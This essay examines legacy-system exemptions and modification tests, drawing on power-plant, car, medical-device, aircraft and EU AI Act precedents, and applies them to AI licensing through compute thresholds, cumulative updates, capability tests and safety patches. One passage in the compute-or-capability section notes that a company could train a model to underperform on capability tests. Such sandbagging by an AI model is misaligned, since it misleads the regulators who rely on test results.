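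*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews Gruenspecht's results alongside later research. Gruenspecht combined estimates of how strongly car sales and scrapping respond to prices with an estimate of what the 1981 standards for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides would cost. He calculated that the standards cut new-car sales by 2% to 5% over five years. In his estimates, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher, while nitrogen oxide emissions fell throughout.

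Gruenspecht projected that the increases would be temporary and that by 1990 carbon monoxide emissions would be 4.5% lower than without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions 15% lower. Nearly all of these figures are forecasts, because the paper was published a year after the standards began. The early increases are so small that a modest error in the price estimates could erase them. The later fall is more certain because it depends only on old cars eventually wearing out.

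Gruenspecht also considered paying owners $250 to scrap a 15-year-old car. He calculated that this would reduce pollution more than the standards did.

### Existing power plants

Power plants last much longer than cars, so an exemption has more time to affect them. From 1971, the federal Clean Air Act limited sulphur dioxide from large new coal boilers. Amendments in 1977 in effect required scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, on new boilers. Congress left existing boilers to the states, whose rules were generally more lenient.

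Lawmakers expected the old boilers to close after about 30 years of service. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) found that over 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018. Owners had good reason to keep them, because a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million, plus up to $2 million a year to run, according to EPA estimates cited in the study. Permits for new coal boilers also took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014.

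Old boilers might have kept running even without the exemption, because Congress may have underestimated how long boilers last. To test this, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) compares exempt boilers with regulated ones, allowing for differences in the boilers and in state rules. The published version reports that the exemption made a boiler 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in a given year, a reduction of 60%. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or nearly seven weeks.

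Those figures imply yearly retirement rates of roughly 1.6% with the exemption and 4% without it. If the rates stayed constant for 41 years, the share of boilers still running would be

with the exemption: 0.984^41 ≈ 52%

without it: 0.96^41 ≈ 19%

Real boilers retire faster as they age, so this only gives an idea of how a small yearly difference adds up.

The cost to the public is much harder to estimate. The published study puts the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, while the 2022 draft put it at up to $65 billion. The estimated effects on retirement and running hours changed far less between versions, so they are a safer guide. The draft also found less bias where states regulated old boilers strictly, as the replacement calculation would predict.

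Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the study, is a long-standing critic of such exemptions. He argued in a discussion published by the Environmental Law Reporter (2016) that they help to win the support of existing polluters but encourage them to keep plants open much longer. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival* (Coysh and colleagues, 2020) analysed how long coal-fired generating units lasted in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012. According to Bialek and colleagues, units retired later where the rules for old and new plants differed more. A comparison between countries can't settle the cause, because a government that wants to protect its coal industry may both exempt old plants and help them stay open in other ways.

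### Older equipment doesn't always cause more harm

An exemption can delay replacement without increasing pollution. Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, modeled how a boiler's owner decides each year whether to scrap the boiler, what fuel a replacement should burn, whether to add a scrubber, and how heavily to use the boiler. Scrapping an exempt boiler ends the exemption. Heutel fitted the model to records of about 1,800 American boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. At the start, 87% were exempt.

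He then simulated policies that the United States had not adopted. When he made the rules 10% stricter but kept the exemption, owners replaced fewer boilers, as new-source bias predicts. But after ten years, emissions were 10% lower than under the actual policy. The replacements that owners gave up would have burned coal, so the country ended up with fewer coal boilers.

Ending the exemption had a much larger effect. About 350 more boilers closed in the first year, and emissions were 60% lower by 1995. When Heutel assumed that a coal boiler could be replaced only by another coal boiler, emissions still fell by about 55%, because owners installed many more scrubbers. But when he modelled the rule as a charge on total emissions rather than on emissions per unit of fuel, the reduction was only about 5%, because owners could comply by running their boilers less. Heutel considers that version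 a poorer description of the law, but the estimated reduction still ranges from 5% to 60% depending on the assumptions.

Heutel's data also have a weakness. To separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of age, he relied on boilers between 15 and 25 years old, only some of which were exempt. Among the coal boilers in this group, 56% of the regulated ones had scrubbers, compared with 11% of the exempt ones. However, the regulated group made up only 1.4% of his observations, and he couldn't tell why some boilers were exempt and others of the same age weren't. If owners with the highest costs lobbied for the exemption, his estimate of the rule's effect would be too high.

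Other studies also found mixed effects. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) estimated that environmental regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Stavins suggests this may be because the fuel efficiency of new coal plants stopped improving in the 1970s, so an old plant may not have been much dirtier than a new one. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) found suggestive evidence of longer plant lives where the rules were strictest, but no discernible effect on fuel efficiency or operating costs.

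Levinson (1999), in *Grandfather regulations, new source bias, and state air toxics regulations*, studied commercial printing and paint manufacturing. According to Heutel, Levinson found no significant difference in the age of equipment between states that exempted existing plants and states that didn't. The rules may have cost too little to change many decisions, just as a licence costing 5 would not change the decision in the worked case. The data may also have been too limited to reveal a small effect.

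The chemical industry provides a clearer case of harm. Becker and Henderson's *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries* examined where firms opened plants, how long the plants survived and how much firms invested between 1963 and 1992. Stavins reports that in this study, federal permit rules reduced plant openings and kept old plants in business, including some organic chemical plants that would otherwise have been unprofitable. Air quality improved more slowly as a result.

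The evidence that exemptions delay replacement is therefore fairly strong when compliance is expensive and equipment lasts for decades. Whether the delay does harm depends on what the new equipment would have been like.

### What a sunset changes

A sunset makes it less profitable to keep an old system because the exemption has a fixed end. Suppose the exemption in the worked case ends after two years, and the company must then pay 45 to license the old system for its third year. The company has four options:

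- Replace the system now: 390 − 95 = 295.
- Keep it for three years and pay for the licence: 300 − 45 = 255.
- Keep it for two years, then build and license a replacement: 200 + 130 − 95 = 235.
- Keep it for two years and shut it down: 200.

Immediate replacement is now the best choice. A sunset after three years would make no difference, because the company could earn the full 300 without needing a licence.

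The company also has to believe that the sunset will happen. If it sees a probability p that the legislature will extend the exemption, keeping the old system is worth

300p + 255 × (1 − p)

on average. That beats 295 only if p is above 89%. But suppose the replacement would earn 120 a year instead of 130. Immediate replacement is then worth 265, and a 23% chance of an extension is enough to make waiting more profitable. A regulator that has postponed deadlines before, as FDA did with e-cigarettes, may find that companies ignore its next one.

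Some environmental laws have set end dates for exemptions. Meyer and Pac's *Analyzing the characteristics of plants choosing to opt-out of the Large Combustion* studied 1,585 European plants whose owners could opt out of emission limits if they accepted eventual closure. Canada's 2012 rules for coal-fired power, which Beale describes in *Coal Fired Electricity*, effectively require traditional plants to close at the end of their economic life. An end date that depends on age spreads the closures over many years, but it lets the newest exempt plants run longest. The newest legacy AI models are usually the most capable, so a single end date for all legacy models would be safer.

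Nash and Revesz (2007) conclude in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* that exemptions without significant limits create undesirable incentives and that fairness doesn't justify them. An expiry date is the simplest limit to write into a law.

Another option is to attach the relief to the company instead of the old system. When the United States introduced tradable sulphur dioxide permits in the 1990s, it gave existing plants free permits based on their past fuel use. Owners kept receiving permits after a plant closed, so Bialek and colleagues think the free permits probably had little effect on decisions to retire boilers. An AI regulator could likewise give each owner of a legacy system a credit towards its next licence. In the worked case, a credit of 45 would make replacement worth 340 again, against 300 for keeping the old system. The credit should cover fees or give the company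 an earlier place in the queue, but it should never excuse the company from safety tests.

### Exemptions and competition

An exemption can also raise prices and protect established companies from new ones. Stavins explains this with a model in which machines cost more to maintain as they age. In a competitive industry, an owner keeps a machine until maintaining it for a year costs as much as it earns that year.

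Suppose yearly maintenance costs 10 times the machine's age. A machine that stays in use for T years must then be earning 10T a year when the owner retires it. Ignoring interest, its earnings over its whole life, after maintenance, are

10T × T − 5T² = 5T²

If a new machine costs 500, machines stay in use for 10 years (T = 10) and each earns 100 a year. Suppose a licence raises the cost of a new machine to 720. Nobody will buy one until a shortage pushes prices up enough for each machine to earn 120 a year. Machines then stay in use for 12 years. The owners of exempt machines collect the extra 20 a year from their customers without having paid for a licence.

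Exempting old systems gives established companies a reason to support strict rules for newcomers. According to Stavins, the benefit is greatest for companies that don't plan to expand, since they avoid the licence while the requirement restrains their competitors' growth.

An AI start-up would be at a similar disadvantage. Suppose it could build a model for 50 and earn 90 by taking customers from an exempt rival. It would enter the market if it didn't need a licence, but not if it needed one that cost 45. The exempt company would then have less need to improve its own model. If both companies had to meet the continuing conditions of a licence, the start-up would still face a high cost of entry, but its rival would no longer have the advantage of avoiding those conditions.

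An exemption for old systems most helps a company that already has a good model and can keep selling it. A large company may not gain if it plans to replace its models every few months, because it would need more licences than a company with a single old product.

### How far this applies to AI

These studies cover cars, boilers and factories, not AI developers, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. Some of the differences between AI and these cases should weaken new-source bias, while others should strengthen it.

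Stavins expects the bias to be worst for equipment with a long natural life. A coal boiler can run for more than 40 years, but AI developers often replace a leading model within months and retire it within about two years. An exemption can't keep a model profitable for decades if customers have lost interest in it.

Competition also pushes developers to replace old models. Suppose a rival's launch would cut the old system's earnings from 100 a year to 60, while an equally modern replacement would earn 120. The gain from replacement would be

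(120 − 60) × 3 = 180

which is far more than the 95 that the new system and its licence cost. This pressure weakens if every rival needs the same licence and decides to wait. Developers abroad or below the compute threshold could still launch new models, so it probably wouldn't disappear.

For most major models, a fast and predictable licence would cost too little to matter. On the earlier figures for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a fee equal to the FDA's for the full review of a Class III device would add about 0.5% to the cost, but leaving the chips idle during a 60-day review would add 42%. Even this extra cost might not stop a company from launching a flagship product, but it could stop one from replacing a less profitable product. A regulator should therefore work hardest to reduce delay.

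Short product lives can also raise the total cost of licensing. A company that keeps one new model for three years pays 45 once, while one that launches a new model every year pays 135 over the same period. Requiring a separate licence for every model would therefore encourage companies to keep even their licensed models longer.

Cheap post-training probably strengthens the bias more than anything else. Suppose the owner of the old system can spend 15 on post-training that raises its earnings to 115 a year, and the law still treats it as a legacy system. The improved system would be worth

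115 × 3 − 15 = 330

A replacement without a licence is worth 340, so the company would still prefer to build one. But a licence costing more than 10 would now change its mind, whereas without the post-training option it had to cost more than 40. This is a realistic concern because post-training can substitute for a large amount of pre-training, as Epoch AI's example of GPT-5 illustrated.

An American emission rule exempted engines built before 1999, so some truck makers put rebuilt old engines in new truck bodies. The Cato Institute cites a report that these trucks were cheaper to run and sold for at least 10% less than new trucks that met the standard. A company could do much the same with an exempt old base model by giving it new post-training, better software tools and a new name.

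Companies may also use exempt models more heavily. A boiler wears out and can't run for more than 8,760 hours a year, but a company can copy a model's parameters, which don't wear out, to thousands more chips. While a new model waits for approval, the company might send the extra work to its legacy model. Officials would miss this effect if they counted only the legacy models still available.

An exemption probably wouldn't keep a developer's best-known model on sale for long, because customers compare it with its rivals every few weeks. The exemption is more likely to prolong the use of cheap older models inside other companies' products, models that a developer uses internally, and old base models that developers keep improving. Outsiders are also least likely to examine these systems.

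### When slower replacement is the purpose

Some people who want AI licensing would consider slower replacement a success. The MIRI treaty and the Sanders-Casar bill both aim to hold back more capable systems, and the deterrent in the worked case would serve that aim.

There is good reason to question the comparison with pollution, because a new boiler usually emits less sulphur dioxide than the one it replaces, whereas a new AI model is usually more capable than its predecessor and may therefore be more dangerous. Even in the power industry, Heutel's simulation found that stricter rules for new boilers reduced both replacement and pollution, because the boilers owners chose not to build would have burned coal.

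In the worked case, if the licence cost of 45 is real spending on tests and staff, replacement costs 95 and produces 90 in extra earnings. It then benefits society only if the licensed system causes at least 5 less in expected harm than the old one over the three years. If it causes 20 less, society would gain 15 from the replacement, which the exemption prevents. If it causes 20 more, replacement would leave society 25 worse off, so keeping the old system is right.

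An exemption for old systems slows companies' move to new ones according to how much a licence costs, regardless of how dangerous the new system is. In the power industry, for example, combined heat and power plants save fuel by generating electricity and using the waste heat in nearby buildings or factories. According to Stavins, a study by Swift found that federal permit rules made some of these plants add expensive pollution controls to turbines that were already clean. Removing a ton of pollution this way cost more than $25,000, at least 25 times as much as reducing it at existing plants.

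A developer might want to replace a poorly tested legacy model with one that is no more capable but much harder to misuse. If the new training run exceeded the threshold, the developer would face the same licence cost as a company attempting a large jump in capability. A rich company could afford that jump more easily than a small company could afford the safer replacement.

Supporters of an exemption can also defend it as a concession needed to reach an agreement. Bialek and colleagues cite Damon and colleagues (2019) among economists who note that grandfathering can help solve the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each use too much of it. For example, fishing crews may accept a limit on the total catch if each boat's share reflects its past catch. AI companies might likewise accept a strict limit on new training runs if they could keep their current models. That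 bargain could be worth making, provided the exemption ends on a fixed date and the companies can't use it to keep improving the old models.

A legislature that wants to delay more capable systems should do so openly, with a limit on training compute or a pause that ends under stated conditions. It could then offer a quick review to developers that agree to replace a legacy model with one that is no more capable and performs better on safety tests. If this review cut the licence cost from 45 to 10, the replacement in the worked case would cost 60 and earn an extra 90, so the company would build it. More capable models would still need the full review, and the regulator would have to check the finished replacement's capabilities before letting the developer use it.

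## When a changed system loses its legacy status

Every exemption for legacy systems needs a modification test, a rule for deciding when a changed system has become a new one. Without one, a developer could retrain an exempt model every month, keep its name, and never apply for a licence. If the test is too strict, even a trivial repair would end the exemption, so developers would leave old models and their faults as they were on the cut-off date.

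The legislature has to decide which changes can end a system's legacy status, what officials should compare the changed system with, and whether a large change brings the whole system under the new rules or only the changed part. American regulators have made these choices for power plants, medical devices and aircraft, and the European Commission has made them for AI models.

### Power plants: a change that increases emissions

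An old power plant loses its exemption from the Clean Air Act's rules for new plants when its owner makes a "modification". The Act defines this as a physical change, or a change in the method of operation, that increases the amount of any air pollutant the plant emits, according to Gremillion's *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation*, a law review comment written before the Supreme Court decided that case.

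EPA excludes routine maintenance, repair and replacement. Replacing one leaking boiler tube is clearly routine, and rebuilding the whole boiler clearly isn't. For projects in between, officials look at the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work.

The increase can be hard to measure. Suppose a boiler emits 100 pounds of sulphur dioxide an hour and runs for 6,000 hours a year because it often breaks down. After an overhaul, it emits 95 pounds an hour and can run for more hours a year.

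| What officials compare | Before | After | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly emissions | 100 pounds | 95 pounds | 5 pounds less |
| Past yearly emissions with those expected at 7,500 hours | 300 tons | 356 tons | 56 tons more |
| Past yearly emissions with the most the boiler could emit | 300 tons | 416 tons | 116 tons more |

New Source Review applies to increases of at least 40 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, so the owner would keep the exemption under the first measure and lose it under the other two. The second measure depends on a forecast. If the owner predicted 6,500 hours instead of 7,500, the increase would be only 9 tons.

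EPA has used all three measures. According to Gremillion, it applied the hourly measure in one programme and a yearly measure in New Source Review. In 1989, a court let EPA treat new cement kilns as a modification because they could emit more in a year, even though they would emit less per hour. A year later, another court ruled that EPA couldn't assume a renovated power plant would run at full capacity, so the agency began comparing past emissions with projected ones.

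#### The Duke Energy case

Duke Energy carried out 29 improvement projects at its coal plants between 1988 and 2000 without getting New Source Review permits. EPA sued in December 2000. Duke called the work routine, although one overhaul cost more than seven times the unit's original price, a difference that may be partly due to inflation. Duke also argued that none of the projects had increased hourly emissions.

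Two lower courts sided with Duke. The appeals court reasoned that Congress had used the same definition of "modification" for both programmes, so EPA had to measure an increase the same way in both. The government at first opposed Supreme Court review, then changed sides. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Respondent Supporting Petitioners* framed the question as whether the Act required one measure for both programmes. In its reply brief, the Department pointed out that the New Source Review rules measure emissions in tons per year and never mention an hourly test.

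The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 2 April 2007 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corp*, 2007). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Supports EPA Clean Air Act Interpretation Against Duke Energy* (2007), the Court found that adding an hourly test would in effect nullify the New Source Review rules, and that EPA's two interpretations only had to be reasonable. Duke settled the case in 2015, almost 15 years after EPA sued.

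In 2003, EPA tried to end such arguments with a rule that would have treated replacing equipment as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the price of a new unit. An owner could have replaced an entire unit as five routine projects. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006 because the statute covers "any physical change".

#### Upgrades that owners put off

A modification test can also discourage useful upgrades. *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) examined manufacturing plants in New York State between 1980 and 1990 and found that New Source Review led owners to modify existing plants less often but did little to make dirty plants close sooner.

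Bushnell and Wolfram returned to the subject in 2012, in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, with data on coal-fired power plants. They found that owners invested less in plants at greater risk of enforcement, but found no discernible effect on emissions or on the plants' use of fuel and labour.

Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that owners avoid changes that could end an exemption, but much weaker evidence that this caused more pollution. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to put off an update, possibly including one that would make the model harder to misuse.

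### Medical devices: equivalence to an earlier product

Under the 510(k) route, the FDA compares a new device with a "predicate", an earlier device that was legal to sell. The new device must have the same intended use. Its technology can differ if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the manufacturer shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A manufacturer that changes a device FDA has already cleared must file again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer makes this judgement first. If it decides no filing is necessary, it keeps its reasons on file, and FDA may not see them until an inspection.

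The weakness of this comparison is that the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Suppose each generation can be 5% riskier than the one before without anyone detecting the difference. After ten generations, the risk would be

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63 times the original

even though every device passed a comparison with its immediate predecessor.

Metal-on-metal hips show how long such a chain can get. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the hip that DePuy recalled in 2010 back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. DePuy had combined features from different branches of that ancestry. British records showed that surgeons had to replace about 13% of these hips within five years.

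One failed product doesn't show how often the 510(k) route goes wrong, and most devices that use it cause no scandal. But an AI law can easily avoid the problem. Officials should compare each new version of a legacy model with the version that existed on the cut-off date, not with the one just before it.

### Aircraft: the changed-product rule

Under American aviation law, by contrast, a manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft must by default meet the safety standards in force when it applies for approval of the change. It can use older standards if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees that the change isn't significant, that it doesn't affect the part in question, or that the newer standard would be impractical or add little safety. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to examine practically the whole aircraft, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate,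 the official approval of a design.

Boeing got its first type certificate for the 737 in 1967. In 2012 it applied to add the 737 MAX to that certificate, and the FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. The FAA treated the changes as significant, so newer standards applied to much of the aircraft, but it accepted older standards for other parts. It also excused Boeing from part of a newer rule on cockpit alerts.

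The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that key FAA certification engineers said they hadn't known about the increase. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and false readings contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

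The changed-product rule was only partly to blame. MCAS was new to the 737, so it would have needed review under either kind of certificate, and a new certificate wouldn't have guaranteed that the right engineers heard about the increase. But an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that officials should assess each change in the context of the whole aircraft. Under the existing process, they could examine the changed parts without fully assessing how they worked with the older ones.

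AI systems raise the same problem. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hospital where one system scores each patient's surgical risk and two others use that score. One advises on anaesthesia, and the other sets how readily an alarm is raised after the operation. A routine update makes the first system more accurate, but its scores no longer match those that engineers used to validate the other two. The alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

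AI licensing could therefore start from the aviation rule and require a developer that changes a legacy model to meet current standards for whatever the change affects. The aviation rule also shows why testers should examine the complete system to determine what the change affects.

### Europe: one third of the original compute

Under the EU AI Act, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. The Act doesn't specify how large the modification has to be. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

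For a dense model that stays the same size, this comes down to the amount of data. The rule of thumb gives

6 × parameters × new tokens > ⅓ × 6 × parameters × original tokens

and the parameters cancel out, so the modifier must use more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, that is more than 5 trillion tokens, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. At the chip prices assumed earlier, the training would cost about $2.9 million.

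A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must use a substitute threshold. If the original model poses systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model the size of Grok-3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier that knew the original compute could use 46 times as much before crossing its threshold. The substitute protects the public when information is missing, but it gives modifiers a reason to estimate the original compute generously.

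According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifier of an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must assess and reduce that risk. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

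#### The original developer's own updates

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the one-third test never applies to the company that built the model. The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. It does the same for legacy models, so a developer could double the training compute of a model it released in 2024 and still have until August 2027 to comply.

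The fixed deadline limits the damage from this reading. If the exemption were permanent, it would be a serious mistake, because the original developer has the weights, the data and the chips, and is more likely than anyone else to make a large change. A training licence should apply the same test to the original developer and to outsiders.

#### High-risk systems

The Act has a different test for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that the rules apply to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly. The Act's preamble equates such a change with a "substantial modification". Schnurr explains that a modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose.

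He gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video interviews. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would count as one if the retailer only retrained the tool on last year's applications, or if the vendor replaced the underlying language model with a newer one.

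Because planned changes don't count, a provider can give itself more room to change a system by describing its plans broadly. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice. CERRE, the think tank that published his paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in flexible rules. A training law could let developers plan updates if each plan stated the maximum compute and the test results at which the developer would stop.

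### Six changes to one model

Suppose a developer trained a legacy model with 10^26 FLOP, a third of which is 3.3 × 10^25. The table applies each test to six common changes. The power-plant, device and aircraft columns are analogies, so a regulator could reasonably reach a different answer in some cases.

| Change | One-third compute test | Power-plant test | Device test | Aircraft test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
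| Fine-tuning on chemistry papers, 1% of original compute | Stays legacy | New if expected harm rises | New if it raises new safety questions | Current standards for chemical risk |
| Reinforcement learning on programming, 10% | Stays legacy | Probably new | Probably new | Current standards for cyber risk |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Unclear | New | May pass as equivalent | New |
| Longer context, 5% | Stays legacy | New if expected harm rises | Probably equivalent | Current standards for long tasks |
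| Tools for running programs and sending email, no training | Stays legacy | New if expected harm rises | New if the intended use changes | Current standards for the whole system |
| A hundred times more inference compute, no training | Stays legacy | Depends on how the developer allows it | Probably equivalent | Current standards at the highest setting |

The result for reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the regulator counts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem and the developer trains it on the best two. At 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, the ratio for attempts of equal length is

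generation : training = 8 × 2 : 2 × 6 = 16 : 12

If the training takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and generating the attempts takes another 2.4 × 10^25, the developer has used 18% of the original compute if only the training counts, or 42% if both do. The Commission counts the compute used to generate discarded samples when developers of systemic-risk models produce private training data, which supports using the higher figure.

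In distillation, a developer uses one model (the teacher) to train another (the student). The teacher doesn't change, so there is no new version of it to compare with the old one. The Commission's guidelines exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total. Technology's Legal Edge, cited earlier, described the opposite rule, but the Commission's annex is the better authority. A student of a legacy model should count as a new model and need a licence only if it meets the usual thresholds. If students could inherit the exemption, developers could build a chain of exempt models like the chain behind DePuy's hip.

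A model's context is the amount of text it can consider at once. Meta extended the context of Llama 3.1 from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000 by training it on roughly 800 billion more tokens, about 5% of its training data. A model with a longer context can work through a whole software project instead of one file, which may matter a great deal for cyber attacks but very little for advice on chemistry.

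Giving a model more inference compute is most like running a power plant for longer hours. Gremillion notes that EPA's rules did not count longer hours alone as a change to the plant. In Duke's case, EPA objected to physical work that would let the plants run for longer. An AI law could similarly count it as a modification when a developer raises the limit on reasoning time, but not when a customer chooses a longer time within the existing limit.

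### Why increments must add up

A developer can avoid almost any size limit on changes by making them in small steps. For example, it could update the same legacy model four times, using 10^25 FLOP each time.

| Update | Share of original compute | Total so far | Total above one third? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10% | 10% | No |
| Second | 10% | 20% | No |
| Third | 10% | 30% | No |
| Fourth | 10% | 40% | Yes |

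Each update is below the one-third threshold, but the fourth brings the total above it. The developer can calculate this in advance, so it should have to apply before starting that update.

The baseline matters as much as the addition. If officials compared each update with the latest version of the model, a developer could increase the total compute by a third every time:

(4/3)^8 ≈ 10

A legacy model that started at 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 after eight updates without failing the test. If every update were compared with the cut-off version, the model would fail at the second update.

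The Commission's guidelines contain no clear rule for adding up successive modifications. Pistillo and Villalobos would combine rounds of fine-tuning under their 15% rule. EPA combines separate projects at a plant only if they are substantially related, and presumes that projects three or more years apart are not. Copying that presumption for AI would be a mistake, because three years is longer than most models' commercial life. A licensing law should count all training since the cut-off date, whatever its purpose. The count never needs to restart, because a model that gets a licence is no longer a legacy system.

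Changes are harder to add up when a model's weights are public. One company might add 20% to an open model and publish the result, and a second might add another 20%, with neither crossing the line alone. The law could require anyone who publishes a modified version of a large model to state the running total, so that the next company can add its own share. This would rely on honest records. Some small developers would ignore the requirement, but few of them could afford enough compute to make a difference.

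Measurement error also matters near the threshold. The Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30%, so a modification reported as 30% of the original could be 39%. A regulator could avoid most of this uncertainty by requiring developers to keep chip records for every update.

### Compute or capability?

A compute test is as easy to apply to a modification as to a new run, but small amounts of training can change a model considerably. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Minerva, an existing language model that Google fine-tuned for mathematics. The fine-tuning improved its performance substantially with less than 10% of the original compute. They also cite UL2R, a training method that can greatly improve performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed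 techniques including fine-tuning and the use of tools. Most improved results on the relevant test by at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

Another weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that it allows a smaller proportional change to a larger model. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. That amount of compute is 30% of the original training compute for a 10^26 FLOP model, but less than 7% for a model the size of Grok-3. A relative threshold treats the two models more equally, but it lets the owner of the larger one do far more training before crossing it.

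A compute test can also end an exemption for no good reason. A developer might use 40% of the original compute to teach a model twenty more languages, with little effect on its ability to help with weapons or hacking.

A capability test would instead measure changes in what the model can do. The baseline would come from the tests proposed earlier for every large legacy model. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of 200 hacking tasks at the cut-off date, and the regulator sets the limit at a rise of 10 percentage points. If four updates each add 4 points, the score reaches 36%. As with compute, each update is within the limit on its own, but the total rise of 16 points exceeds it.

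Chance makes small steps even harder to judge. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference between scores of 20% and 24% is

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 200 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 200) ≈ 4.1 percentage points

so a 4-point rise could easily be luck. The rise from 20% to 36% is about 3.6 times its standard error and almost certainly real. Comparing every version with the original therefore prevents evasion and makes the measurement more reliable.

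As with a new run, though, capability test results come only after training, so a regulator that relied on them alone would often learn about a dangerous change too late to stop it. A company could also train a model to perform badly on the tests.

The two tests work better together. Compute can determine when a developer must test, and the results can determine whether the model keeps its status:

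- The developer repeats the tests each time its total extra compute passes another 10% of the original, and before it releases new tools or raises the inference limit.
- Legacy status ends if the results rise above the cut-off baseline by more than a set margin.
- It also ends once the extra compute passes a third of the original, unless the regulator agrees beforehand that the additional training is narrow and harmless.

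The 10% interval is a judgement call. It would have required a test after the first of the four updates, and it matches the share of post-training in Epoch AI's illustration of how GPT-5 could outperform a larger model. The regulator should require a test after any fine-tuning on a plainly dangerous subject, such as the chemistry papers in the table, regardless of the compute used.

### Safety patches

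A safety patch is a change a developer makes to correct a fault or prevent misuse, such as fine-tuning the chatbot in the earlier nerve-agent example to refuse. A modification test should let developers make these patches quickly and cheaply.

Under a one-third compute test, a patch is almost always small enough for a system to keep its legacy status. But if all increments are added together, a developer that has already used 33% could lose its exemption by making a 1% patch. That gives it a reason to leave the fault unfixed, much as power plant owners put off upgrades. Leaving patches out of the total solves this problem but encourages developers to describe other training as safety work.

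Under a capability test, a working patch shouldn't count against the developer, because it makes the model less able or less willing to do the dangerous thing. The test would also show whether a supposed patch had made the model better at something else. But a full round of testing could take weeks, during which anyone who knew about the fault could exploit it.

Older industries have dealt with such changes in different ways:

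- **Power plants.** EPA's 2002 rules excluded projects that reduced one pollutant, even if they increased another. A federal appeals court struck this exclusion down in 2005 because the statute covers an increase in any pollutant.
- **Medical devices.** FDA generally doesn't require a new 510(k) for a software change that only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device.
- **Aircraft.** The FAA can order owners to make a repair. In November 2020 it required changes to MCAS before the 737 MAX could fly again.
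- **Products sold in the EU.** Schnurr reports that the Commission's general product guidance lets companies treat software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Draft guidance on the EU's cybersecurity law adds a check for new ways to attack the product.

The FDA's approach, with a later check to prevent abuse, suits AI best. A developer could install a patch immediately and notify the regulator within a few days, stating the fault, the training data and the compute. The developer would then have 30 days to run the same capability tests as for any other update. The patch's compute would count toward the total only if the tests showed a meaningful rise in dangerous abilities. In that case, the regulator could also order the developer to restore the previous version and use a filter to block the dangerous requests.

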